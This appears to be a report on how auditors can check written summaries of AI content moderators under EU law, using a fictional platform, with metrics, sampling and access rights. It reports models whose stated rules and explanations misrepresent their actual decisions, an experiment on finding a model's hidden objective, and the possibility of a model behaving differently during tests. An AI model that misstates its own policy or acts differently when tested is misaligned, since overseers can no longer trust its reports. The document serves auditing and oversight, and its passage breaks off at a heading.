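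A slur also makes a message more hateful, so this test alone does not prove that AutoMod ignores meaning. Shukla and colleagues therefore had a language model write harmless sentences that used sensitive words to teach or encourage people. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of them at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest. To test whether earlier messages made a difference, the researchers sent 100 hateful messages, then sent them again with 100 harmless ones in between. AutoMod blocked the same 35 hateful messages both times.

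Together, these results form part of an extracted policy: for English hate speech, AutoMod reacts mostly to particular words and largely ignores their context. A 2025 study by Hartmann and colleagues, which Shukla and colleagues cite, reported a similar weakness in commercial moderation services, which often relied on the names of groups, such as "black".

In the Twitch tests, some messages vanished before AutoMod recorded a decision, apparently because an earlier filter had caught certain slurs. That filter may also have stopped some of the 110 messages, in which case the results partly reflect the filter rather than AutoMod. Twitch also kept banning the test accounts, so the team had to create 30 of them.

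### Ask the moderator

If the moderator is a language model rather than a classifier, an analyst can ask it what it removes and which exceptions it makes. She would ask the same questions several times in fresh conversations because, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, both a model's answers and its explanations can change from one run to the next. She would then turn the answers into rules and compare those rules with the model's decisions.

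If the analyst asked Tavla's moderator about its policy, it would probably repeat the five lines in its prompt. She would have a second copy of the documented policy but still know nothing about the condition on the first sentence. She might learn more by removing the five lines from the prompt, but she would be questioning a moderator that Tavla doesn't use.

Language models also describe their own rules poorly when the prompt contains no written policy. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) prompted four models for their rules on 45 kinds of harmful request and compared those stated rules with 47,496 observations of the models' behavior. On average, behavior matched the stated rules in 80% of cases for OpenAI's o4-mini, 55% for GPT-4.1, 29% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 25% for Llama 3.3. The o4-mini figure excludes 13 categories for which it gave no clear rule. In most mismatches,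 a model complied with a kind of request that its stated rules committed it to always refusing.

The true gap may be smaller. Many of the requests were reworded versions of others, and the software counted any substantial reply without a standard refusal phrase as compliance. The models were also deciding which requests to answer, not which posts to remove. Even so, 25% is too low for an auditor to accept a model's description of its policy without testing it.

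Explanations of individual decisions do somewhat better. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions about health, business and ethics. Five other models predicted how each model would answer a slightly different question, first without and then with its explanation of the original answer. An explanation that raised accuracy from 80% to 84%, for example, would close a fifth of the gap to perfect prediction. Across the 18 models, explanations closed 11–37% of the gap. They also helped more than explanations that other models wrote for the same answers, even when those models were stronger. This suggests a model has some information about its own decisions that an outsider lacks.

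But 5–15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A moderator that gave a neutral reason for removing posts about one group, but kept equivalent posts about another, would mislead an auditor in the same way.

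Asking the moderator how a post would have to change to flip the decision is more useful, because the analyst can check the answer by submitting the edited post. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the models' edits usually flipped the decision but changed far more of the text than necessary. When the researchers asked for the smallest possible edit, the models typically changed too little to flip the decision.

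Larger models are better at editing a text to flip their own decision. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models on film reviews and simple logical inferences. Each doubling in model size was associated with a 12-percentage-point rise in the share of edits that flipped the decision. When the team asked models to name the reasons for a decision before editing the text, the edits came closer to the words that people considered important but flipped the decision less often. An auditor might well have found these explanations more convincing, even though they were worse guides to what the models did.

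Madsen, Chandar and Reddy found in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) that how far a model's explanations can be trusted also depends on the task. A good result on film reviews is therefore weak evidence that a model's explanations of harassment decisions can be trusted. But asking for explanations takes little effort, and the answers can include features that the analyst had not thought of testing. If the analyst asks Tavla's moderator how Ela could have kept her post up, it might answer that she should mention the police first. The analyst can then make that change to 50 similar posts, submit them and count how many stay up.

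## How faithful must a summary be, and how is that measured?

To test a summary, an analyst needs posts that were not used to write it. She uses the summary to predict the moderator's decision on each post, then compares her prediction with the actual decision. Fidelity is the share of posts she predicts correctly, so 940 matches in 1,000 posts is a fidelity of 94%. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) uses the same formula for surrogate models.

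The number is easy to compute but also easy to misread, because moderators leave most posts alone.

### How an empty summary reaches 98%

Suppose Tavla's moderator examines 1,000,000 posts in a month and removes 20,000 of them. A summary that reads "The moderator removes nothing" is right about the other 980,000, so its fidelity is 98%. An analyst then writes a serious draft, with these results:

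| | Moderator removed | Moderator kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft predicts removal | 12,000 | 9,800 | 21,800 |
| Draft predicts no removal | 8,000 | 970,200 | 978,200 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

The draft matches 982,200 decisions, a fidelity of 98.22%. That is barely better than the empty summary, and the draft misses 40% of the removals. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in medicine. A melanoma-detection app has a claimed accuracy of 99.8%, but melanoma is so rare that an app that never detected it could score about as well.

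Other measures separate the two summaries much better. Recall and precision work as they do in transparency reports, except that the moderator's decision counts as the right answer, even if it was a bad one.

| Measure | Formula | Empty summary | Draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | matching decisions ÷ all decisions | 98% | 98.22% |
| Recall | correctly predicted removals ÷ actual removals | 0% | 60% |
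| Precision | correctly predicted removals ÷ predicted removals | undefined | 55% |
| Cohen's kappa | (fidelity − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) | 0 | 0.57 |
| Skill | 1 − (mismatches ÷ mismatches of the empty summary) | 0 | 0.11 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. Someone who marked 21,800 posts for removal at random would still match the moderator on 95.91% of posts, so the most anyone could improve on chance is 4.09 percentage points. The draft's agreement with the moderator is 2.31 points above chance, which is 57% of the possible improvement, or a kappa of 0.57.

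The last row adapts a measure from *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026), which compares a simple model with an explicitly chosen reference, using squared differences between probabilities. For yes-or-no decisions, this amounts to counting mismatches. The draft has 17,800 mismatches and the empty summary has 20,000, so the draft has only 11% fewer.

The same draft has a kappa of 0.57, which looks respectable, and a skill of 0.11, which looks poor. The scores differ because kappa compares the draft with random guessing, which is much easier to beat than the empty summary used as the baseline for skill. Majumdar and colleagues used another common correction, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, to compare two models' decisions on Bluesky posts. AC1 would be worse than either score here, because on Tavla's million posts it would be 0.98 for both the draft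 and the empty summary. An auditor is better off starting with recall and precision, because they show which kind of mistake the summary makes.

Testing on equal numbers of removed and kept posts would expose the empty summary, because its fidelity would fall to 50%. Mazzoni and Failla include this kind of baseline in their benchmark. A program that always output "no rules broken" was correct in 50% of cases, while Laya, given all the written rules, was correct in 37%.

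But a balanced test overstates the draft's precision. The draft wrongly predicts removal for 1% of kept posts, or 200 of 20,000. Against 12,000 correct predictions of removal, that raises precision from 55% to 98%. An auditor who samples this way has to weight the results to match the real mix of posts.

### What the average hides

Burger shows that overall disagreement is the average of the disagreement in each group of posts, weighted by the group's size. Small groups therefore hardly affect it. If 3% of posts on Tavla are in Maltese, and a summary matches 80% of the decisions on those and 98.5% of the rest, its overall fidelity is 97.9%, even though it is wrong about one in five posts in Maltese.

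Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) propose two measures of how fidelity differs between groups in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*. The first is the gap between average fidelity and fidelity for the worst-served group, which is 17.9 points for Maltese. The second is the average difference between pairs of groups. They tested four ways of explaining a model on data about income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. Fidelity differed by up to 7% between groups, and for disadvantaged groups it was up to 21% below the average. Giving the groups equal weight when fitting the explanations narrowed the gaps but did not close them.

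This data didn't concern moderation, and it included each person's sex or race. A platform often doesn't know its users' ethnicity, so an auditor may have to group posts by whom they discuss. She can still check language and policy category directly.

Agreement can vary a good deal by policy category. In *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026), language models agreed with Bluesky's own moderation service on whether a post was rude for 84–91% of posts. Across rudeness, intolerance and threats, agreement reached as high as 98%. Tavla's summary will probably also predict decisions on home addresses (line 3) better than those on insults (line 2), and a single figure for all five lines would hide the difference.

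Borderline posts need separate attention too. In one of Burger's experiments, on artificial data, simple models imitated a neural network near 50 points where the network was almost undecided. Their skill, measured against a constant guess, was 0.74 across the whole surrounding area but only 0.26 close to those points. On Tavla, the equivalent would be sarcastic compliments and quoted threats, which users are also likely to argue about.

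### Posts the summary leaves open

Coverage is the share of posts for which the summary gives any answer. Tavla's five lines give no answer for a quoted threat that includes the sender's phone number, because lines 3 and 5 conflict.

Suppose an auditor takes 1,000 removed posts. The summary's five lines give a definite answer for 700 of them, and 665 of those answers are right. Tavla could report 95%, counting only the answered posts, or 66.5%, counting them all. If it deleted a line that was often wrong, the 95% would rise but the summary would be less useful. The auditor needs to know coverage, the share of posts that get a definite answer, as well as fidelity. To measure coverage, she can have two people apply the summary separately and count a post as unanswered if they disagree about what the summary predicts.

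A summary can have full coverage and still be incomplete. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) call an explanation complete if it omits nothing that influenced the model. Line 5 omits the moderator's condition about the first sentence, so it gives a clear but wrong answer about Ela's post with the phone number blacked out.

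### Can a reader predict the next decision?

Software may apply a summary well even when people cannot, as in IBM's study of Granite Guardian. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the term simulatability for how well people can predict a model's outputs from its explanations.

Altered posts make a good test, because a reader cannot simply recall an old decision. The auditor might move Ela's sentence about the police to the front, ask people what the moderator will do and then submit the new version. She needs their answers with and without the summary, since people can guess many decisions unaided. The measure that Mayne and colleagues used, the share of the gap to perfect prediction that an explanation closes, then works for summaries too:

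normalized gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

A negative gain means the summary misleads people. Mayne and colleagues took their altered cases from real data and let them differ from the original in at most two features, because artificial edits can produce cases that would never occur.

Human readers are expensive, so researchers often replace them with language models. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan et al., 2026) found that these stand-ins can do well without using the explanation. In the study, language models predicted how smaller models would classify texts such as film reviews and short biographies. The smaller models had misclassified half of the test texts, so a stand-in that always gave the correct label would have scored 50%. On several datasets, the stand-ins scored above 70% with no explanation and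 no examples. Adding explanations usually changed little. In a test on biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, a list of academic words worked as well as a list of dental words as an explanation of "dentist".

A language model would likewise guess that Tavla removes death threats, whatever the summary said about them. Poché and colleagues recommend using several stand-ins and including extra cases in which the model made mistakes. For Tavla, that means including many posts like Ela's, where the moderator does the opposite of what a sensible reader expects.

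A detailed explanation can also do harm. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained models to explain their own unusual behavior and gave the explanations to five other models. The weaker models then made better predictions and the stronger ones made worse ones, because the explanations were confident and specific but often wrong. Each explanation covered a single episode rather than a whole policy, but an extracted policy can be just as specific and wrong.

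### When the model changes

A fidelity figure describes the moderator as it was when it was tested. The best recent evidence on how long such a figure stays accurate comes from outside moderation. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) made 248,400 calls to language models over 13 months, asking them how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university.

Only one of the four models Facchini tested in September 2025, a dated version of GPT-4.1, was still available in the same way a year later. Its overall pattern of bias had changed significantly, even though the name and the prompt were the same. The advantage for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth, and a smaller advantage for French names had disappeared. None of the individual changes passed the strictest test, so the evidence for a change comes from the combined pattern. All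 four replacement models also favored founders from elite universities, but their overall patterns of bias differed from those of the older models. One replacement showed the preference mainly in whom it funded rather than how much it gave.

Similar evidence exists for content classifiers. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a review, cites 2023 work by Pozzobon on Perspective, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity. Perspective's scores differed significantly between evaluation periods, enough to change the rankings of other models that researchers scored with it.

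If Tavla licenses its model from a provider, its summary can therefore go out of date without anyone at Tavla changing the prompt. Tavla may not be able to tell when this has happened. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) compared the documentation of five commercial moderation services, and only Google's named the model version. Facchini proposes that every response include the model version and that a change of model trigger a new audit.

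An auditor can measure stability by running the same posts through the moderator before and after an update. She should measure fidelity and also count the decisions that changed. Suppose a summary matches 1,900 of 2,000 decisions in May and 1,900 again in June. Fidelity is 95% both times, yet the moderator may have reversed its decisions on 120 posts, 60 that the summary used to predict correctly and 60 that it used to get wrong. She should also submit some posts twice on the same day, because a language model can give different decisions on the same post without any update, and no summary can predict those differences.

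### How many decisions to check

If a summary is wrong about 1% of decisions, the chance that it matches all 300 decisions in a random sample is 0.99^300, or about 5%. An auditor who checks 300 random decisions and finds no mismatches can say with 95% confidence that the summary's true error rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. If she finds no mismatches, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of decisions checked, so lowering it to 0.1% requires about 3,000 decisions. A single mismatch in 300 raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

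If the summary is wrong on 1% of Tavla's million posts, it could miss 10,000 of the moderator's 20,000 removals. A random sample of 300 posts would also contain only about six removals, so it is better to sample removed and kept posts separately. If the summary matches the moderator's decision on all 300 removed posts, it probably misses fewer than 200 removals. A clean sample of 300 kept posts proves less, because a 1% error rate on the 980,000 kept posts would still mean 9,800 wrongly predicted removals, exactly as many as in the analyst's draft. To check precision, the auditor would have to sample from the posts that the summary marks for removal, which she can find only if software applies the summary to every post.

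An auditor who checks 300 decisions in each of the EU's 24 official languages must check 7,200 for one outcome, such as removals, and 14,400 if she also checks kept posts. At two minutes per decision, the 7,200 take 240 hours, or 480 if two people read each post. A very large platform can afford to pay for that work. In some languages Tavla may have removed fewer than 300 posts, in which case the auditor can check them all.

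Testing 24 languages also makes it more likely that an inaccurate summary will pass by luck in at least one of them. If the summary were wrong about 1% of removals in every language, there would be a 70% chance that at least one of the 24 samples contained no mismatch. To be 95% confident about all 24 languages together, she would need about 615 removals in each, or 14,760 in total.

*Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) examines which sampling methods suit DSA audits. Simple random sampling gives every post the same chance of selection and works for overall rates. Stratified sampling divides posts into groups, such as languages or types of content, and samples within each. It suits a summary better, but it can produce groups that are too numerous or too small to interpret. With 24 languages, five lines and two outcomes, Tavla would have 240 groups, and sampling 300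 from each would mean reviewing 72,000 decisions. An auditor would have to choose which groups to test, perhaps covering every line in the six languages with the most complaints and only lines 1 and 5 in the others.

They also distinguish samples taken before moderation from samples taken afterwards. Many researchers can collect only posts that are still public. In such a sample the moderator has kept every post, so the empty summary would have a fidelity of 100%. Sekwenz and colleagues also cite research on Twitter in which about 2% of posts became unavailable each month, so a sample should be collected throughout the audited year. It should also include the surrounding conversation, because "yes, let's do that" may be harmless or hateful depending on the post it answers.

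The samples in the first DSA audits were much smaller. Sekwenz and colleagues report that EY typically tested 25 items when there were more than 250 to choose from, and at least 15 more if it found an exception. Deloitte tested 16 notices at the online shop Zalando. A sample of 25 with no exceptions rules out only error rates above about 11%, and a sample of 16 only those above 17%. One exception in 40 gives about the same 11% limit, so EY's extra items only make up for the exception. Samples of this size may be enough to check whether a company follows a routine, but they are far too small to check a summary of a moderator that makes millions of decisions.

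### Right about the moderator, wrong about the law

All these measures compare the summary with the moderator. They don't test whether the moderator's decisions are lawful, so a summary can accurately describe unlawful decisions or misdescribe lawful ones.

The extracted line about "goat" predicted every removal in its test, although 90% of the removed posts were harmless jokes. If Tavla corrected the moderator to keep those 900 jokes, the moderator's decisions would improve, but the old line would still predict that it removes them.

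Some mistakes in a summary also make the moderator look better than it is. Suppose the moderator handles 1,000 posts that quote abuse to report it and wrongly removes 100, while line 5 predicts that it will keep them all. The summary's fidelity on these posts is 90%, and every mismatch is a moderator error. A documented policy is especially prone to this because it describes what the platform wanted to happen. An auditor who finds mismatches should therefore read those posts before concluding that only the summary needs correcting.

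Sekwenz and colleagues propose legal content analysis, adapted from a social science method, to judge whether decisions are right. The auditor first writes a codebook for each risk, listing the relevant legal provisions or, for a risk such as harm to elections, criteria written for that risk. At least two people apply the codebook to every post in the sample. The auditor measures their agreement with Cohen's kappa or a similar statistic, and a supervisory team of experts settles the disagreements.

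A test of Tavla's summary would need three entries for each sampled post: the summary's prediction, the moderator's action and the coders' decision. The people who record the predictions should not see the coders' decisions, since they might otherwise interpret a vague line in the summary to match them.

Coders do not always agree on which decision is right. On the disputed Bluesky posts, Majumdar and colleagues' two reviewers agreed poorly on which decision was better (a kappa of 0.27) and about as poorly on which passages better supported it. In *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, human moderators agreed with one another on 83–92% of posts when judging rudeness. An auditor who reports that a moderator is right 90% of the time should therefore also report how often her coders agreed. Fidelity is easier to measure because the moderator's decisions are on record.

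### Does anyone set a number?

No law, guideline or technical standard appears to specify how faithful a summary must be. The European Commission's audit regulation leaves the materiality threshold to the auditor. Recital 33 suggests that auditors identify a margin of error and justify it, but does not set one.

The AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" only from high-risk systems, and ordinary moderators are not high-risk. The requirement also concerns how well a system does its job, not how well a text describes it. Even for system accuracy, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no adopted standard, benchmark, guideline or court ruling that explains what "appropriate" means. They expect prEN 18229-2, a European standard on accuracy and robustness now in preparation, to cover procedure, such as how to choose and document a measure, and to leave acceptable error rates to providers.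 *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) explains that such standards are voluntary, but a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the law.

Work on explanations has not produced a numerical threshold either. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical specification on explainability whose stated scope is to describe approaches and methods (ISO/IEC, 2025). Sovrano and colleagues rated ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness and stability, then combined the ratings into a score for each relevant duty in the AI Act. They relied on expert judgment because no general numerical measures of these properties exist. They set no minimum scores and warn that a high score does not prove compliance.

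Sekwenz and colleagues found that EY used a 5% margin of error in its audit of Snapchat, and KPMG's report on AliExpress also refers to exceptions in more than 5% of a selection. If auditors applied a 5% threshold to overall fidelity, the empty summary would pass, because it is wrong about only 2% of posts.

### Deriving a threshold from harm

An auditor could instead start with what happens if she relies on the summary and it is wrong. For each line, she estimates how serious one undetected error would be, how many people it would affect and whether an appeal could put it right. She then decides how many such errors in a year would change her conclusion, and divides that number by the decisions the line covers. The result is a threshold for that line, which also determines the size of the sample. With invented figures for Tavla:

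| Line | Decisions a year | Undetected errors that would change the conclusion | Threshold | Decisions to check if none mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, threats | 60,000 | 60 | 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 2, insults | 400,000 | 20,000 | 5% | about 60 |
| 5, quoted abuse | 24,000 | 240 | 1% | about 300 |

An undetected error on line 1 may leave a threat online while the auditor believes that the moderator has removed it. An error on line 2 usually concerns an insult, and one on line 5 may cost a victim the post in which she reported abuse. The middle column is a moral judgment that can't be calculated, but including it in the table lets a critic ask why 60 threats would matter and 50 would not.

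Small errors add up, so the auditor also has to consider the lines together. She could weight each kind of error, for example by counting one missed threat as 100 missed insults. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that any such weight assumes people can compare very different harms on one scale, which many would reject when one of the harms is a death. Separate thresholds avoid some of this problem, though the auditor makes a similar comparison whenever she sets a stricter threshold for one line than for another.

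### The case against one fixed number

A fixed minimum score for faithfulness would make results comparable across platforms and stop auditors paid by the platforms they audit from quietly lowering the standard. It would also make two competent firms less likely to reach opposite conclusions about the same summary.

But no single measure works for every rule. Overall fidelity fails because an empty summary can score well on it, and kappa fails because it falls when violations are rare. Suppose a summary catches 60% of removals and wrongly predicts removal for 1% of kept posts, like the analyst's draft. If the moderator removes one post in 50, kappa is 0.57. If it removes one in 500, kappa is 0.18, although the summary's error rates are the same. A minimum kappa of 0.5 would therefore reject summaries of rules on rare but serious abuse and approve equally good summaries of rules on common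 nuisances.

The right pass mark also depends on what the auditor wants to know. A summary that misses 40% of removals is useless as proof that Tavla follows its terms, but it may help a regulator decide where to look first. A platform that knew the pass mark could write its summary to reach it, for instance by describing in detail how the moderator handles easy posts but leaving its handling of hard ones vague.

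A standard could specify the method instead. It might require the auditor to report recall and precision for each line and major language, coverage, the number of decisions checked, the model version and a comparison with the empty summary. The auditor would still choose the thresholds, but she would have to do so before testing and publish her reasons. If she accepted a 5% error rate for insults but only 0.1% for threats, the Commission and Tavla's users could read her reasons and dispute them.

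## What access does an auditor need to check a summary?

An auditor needs the moderator's decisions and the posts they apply to in order to measure fidelity. She also needs a way to submit new posts if she wants to run paired tests. A platform may offer one kind of access without the other, and each lets her check different claims in Tavla's five lines.

### A ladder of access

| Access | What the auditor can check | What she still cannot check |
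|---|---|---|
| The document alone | Whether the five lines are clear, match the terms and conflict with one another, as lines 3 and 5 do | Whether the moderator follows any of them |
| Public data | Whether posts that lines 1 to 4 forbid are still up | What the moderator removes, and so whether line 5 protects anyone |
| Queries to a test copy | Which features flip a decision, such as condemning quoted abuse in the first sentence | Whether the live moderator behaves the same way, and how many users this affects |
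| The log of real decisions, with the posts | How often each line predicts the decision, in each language | What caused the decisions |
| The prompt, cut-offs, model version and change history | Whether the model received the five lines, and from what date | Whether the model followed them |
| The model itself | Whether unusual posts set off behavior that the five lines leave out | What the rest of the pipeline does |
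| The live system | What happens today to a post that goes through the whole pipeline | What happened earlier in the year |

The table lists types of access roughly in order of how reluctant a platform is to grant them, but those lower in the table don't replace those above. An auditor who had the model's weights but no log could study the moderator for months without learning how many abuse victims had posts removed.

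The kinds of access work best in combination. Suppose paired tests on a copy of Tavla's moderator show that it keeps posts quoting abuse only when the author condemns the abuse in the first sentence. The log then shows that 9,000 of the year's 24,000 decisions on posts quoting abuse concerned posts that didn't open with a condemnation, and that the moderator removed 8,600 of them. If most of those removals came after June, the change history may show that Tavla replaced the model that month. No single source would have given the auditor the cause, the scale and the date.

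Public data is weak evidence of a moderator's mistakes, because the moderator may never have examined a threat that is still up, or a human reviewer may have restored it. In tests on the live system, a test threat could reach a real person, so the auditor would need a closed space for such posts, like the private channels in the Twitch study.

To conclude that the five lines described the moderator all year, an auditor probably needs the log, the change history and a test copy.

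### What a hired auditor can demand

In principle, the auditor Tavla hires can get all of this. Article 5(2) of the audit regulation requires Tavla to give her, without undue delay, access to all data necessary for the audit, including personal data, and to documentation, IT systems, test environments, staff, premises and relevant subcontractors. Under Article 5(3), Tavla must help her run tests, even if an outside contractor holds the information she needs. The European Commission's examples in recital 13 include the results of contractors' moderation and the guidance their reviewers use. Recital 30 mentions tests in production systems, meaning the live service.

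The right extends only to what is "necessary", and the regulation names algorithmic systems but not model weights, so Tavla could argue that a test copy is enough. Before the audit, the two sides must sign an agreement with procedures for requesting data and settling disputes, and the auditor must attach it to her report. She should list the decision log and every version of the prompt in that agreement, because she can't fine Tavla or search its offices.

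If Tavla refuses, the auditor can issue a disclaimer of opinion, and Tavla would risk a fine from the Commission for breaching its duty to cooperate. These consequences may not be enough to make a platform hand over a document. Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* describes how X told its first auditor, FTI Consulting, that a separate assessment of data-related risks existed, then failed to produce it. Most auditors in the first round kept to procedural checks, so they tested little of the access Article 5(2) allows.

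### What regulators can demand

The Commission has much stronger powers. Under Article 72 of the Council of the EU's text of the DSA, it can order a very large platform to give access to its databases and algorithms and to explain them. It can also require the platform to keep documents, and it can appoint outside experts to help. Article 69 lets its officials enter premises, copy records, question staff and demand explanations of algorithms during an inspection.

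These inspections can extend to any other business that may reasonably know about a suspected infringement. Article 67, which covers requests for information, lists auditors as an example, and the company that supplies Tavla's model would probably qualify too. A business that intentionally or negligently gives misleading information in reply can be fined up to 1% of its annual income or worldwide turnover. If Tavla answered such a request with its five lines and presented them as a description of the moderator's behavior, the missing condition in line 5 could expose it to that fine.

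Under the EU's Digital Services Act, national authorities supervise smaller platforms. *Digital Services Enforcement*, on legalblog.ie, reproduces their main powers. A national regulator can require a platform, or another business likely to have the information, to provide information about a suspected infringement. It can also inspect premises or ask a court to order an inspection. For a forum with 200,000 users, the regulator could probably obtain the prompt and the decision log. But it would first have to suspect an infringement, and it could not use Article 40(3), which requires only very large services to explain their algorithms.

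Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, has a more direct power under section 100 of the Online Safety Act 2023. It can require a service to carry out a test or demonstration and let Ofcom watch the results remotely in real time. It could ask Tavla to submit 50 versions of Ela's post while Ofcom staff watched. The Commission could probably arrange something similar under Article 72, but that article mentions access and explanations, not tests. Ofcom's power also covers smaller services.

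### What researchers can obtain

*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two routes to data for researchers. One of them, Article 40(4) of the DSA, lets vetted researchers obtain data that is not public. They must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. Their research must concern systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them. They apply to a national regulator, and the platform's Digital Services Coordinator decides.

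This route could give researchers most of what they need to check a summary. Recital 13 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lists examples of data they can request, including data on moderation systems, changelogs and archives of moderated content. Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but researchers may also request data that a catalogue leaves out. The recital's list doesn't include model weights or queries to a test copy, but it isn't exhaustive, so researchers could still request them, with less certainty of success.

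A changelog matters even to a researcher who already has the data. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) describes a study during which the platform did not reveal temporary changes to its algorithm. If Tavla tightened its moderator for two weeks around an election, a policy extracted from data from those weeks would describe settings that were no longer in use.

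Article 40(12) covers data that is public on the platform. Researchers apply directly to the platform and don't need to work at a university. The platform usually provides the data through an API, an interface that lets software request it in bulk.

Official research APIs can give auditors much less data than users see. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, report a test with controlled accounts on Instagram and TikTok during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections. They recorded everything the platforms sent to these accounts, then requested the same posts through the APIs. Instagram's minimum follower count alone excluded 49% of the posts. For each TikTok post, the API returned 32 of the 186 data fields that a browser receives. The missing fields largely described the platforms' own interventions, such as moderation labels and flags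 for reduced reach.

On Tavla, such an API would hide the milder restrictions, so a researcher might count a post as kept when the moderator had shown it to hardly anyone.

### The case against X

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. Of that, €40 million was for breaches of Article 40(12), which covers access to public data. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) analyzes the decision from a partly redacted copy that a US House of Representatives committee published.

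For five months after the duty took effect, X had no process for assessing researchers' applications and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. It rejected researchers for being outside the EU or lacking an affiliation, though Article 40(12) allows neither reason, and steered rejected applicants toward paid access. Its terms also banned scraping, the automated copying of pages. The Commission found that a contractual ban on independent access directly contradicts Article 40(12), and that eligible researchers don't need the platform's permission to scrape. It did not find a breach in how long X gave researchers access.

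X has since agreed to give eligible researchers free access, screen applications faster and stop forbidding them to scrape public data, under a plan the Commission accepted in July 2026 (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an outside audit of the changes. The European Board for Digital Services had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures, and the Commission clarified several points in response. Bekavac and Palmieri object that X doesn't define the "appropriate volumes of data" it promises, and that it could still block scrapers by technical means after lifting the contractual ban.

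X is also fighting the fine. Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA* reports three appeals to the EU's General Court in February 2026. The US government applied in September to intervene on X's side (US Department of Justice, *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp*, 2026). A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was ready to defend its position in court (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). The case was still pending then.

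Researchers have had quicker results in a national court. On 17 February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a research and advocacy group, quota-free access to public data through X's API until the end of June. The group wanted to study risks ahead of the Hungarian elections (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026, *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*).

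None of this gives anyone X's decision log. Even if X carries out its plan perfectly, researchers who use Article 40(12) can look for violations that its moderators missed but not for posts they wrongly removed. Researchers have to use the vetted route to look for wrongful removals, and that route fully opened only in October 2025.

### Is querying enough?

In many audits of AI systems, the auditor can only submit inputs and record outputs, without seeing inside the model or learning how the company built it. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that this level of access cannot support a rigorous audit.

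Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need more than the ability to query a system. Queries show only how the system handles the inputs someone thought to try, which is a poor basis for predicting how it will handle others. They also don't let an auditor study the system's components separately, and they give little help in tracing a failure to its cause. Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to have access to the model's internals, so that they can search for failures much more efficiently and fine-tune the model to bring out hidden behavior. They also want auditors to have information about the system, such as its code, training data, deployment and the company's own test results. To prevent leaks, auditors could work through restricted interfaces or in secure rooms, under legal duties of confidentiality.

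*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which four teams tried to find the hidden goal a model had been trained to pursue. The three teams with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. This suggests that auditors may need more than query access, but the experiment covered only four teams and one model. It also doesn't show whether the weights or the training data mattered more, because the successful teams had both.

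Solarova and colleagues recommend systematic querying, in which auditors simulate users and analyze how the algorithm responds. This would be a large improvement on the traditional techniques used in the first DSA audits, and auditors can do it without access to the platform's model weights. Solarova and colleagues don't treat it as complete, however, and cite research by Lam and colleagues indicating that input-output tests alone miss many of the harms that arise from how people use a system.

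A behavioral summary is a claim about the AI moderator's decisions, so those decisions are the most direct evidence for or against it. An auditor who found a suspicious pattern inside the model would still have to check whether it changed what happened to any posts.

Casper and colleagues seem right that queries are not enough to check Tavla's summary, but the auditor needs the information about deployment more than the weights. She needs the log to know how common each kind of post is, and the prompt and change history to know which moderator she queried. The weights would matter more if she suspected that Tavla had trained the model to behave differently for certain users or during tests, because ordinary queries might never trigger that behavior.

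### Four obstacles

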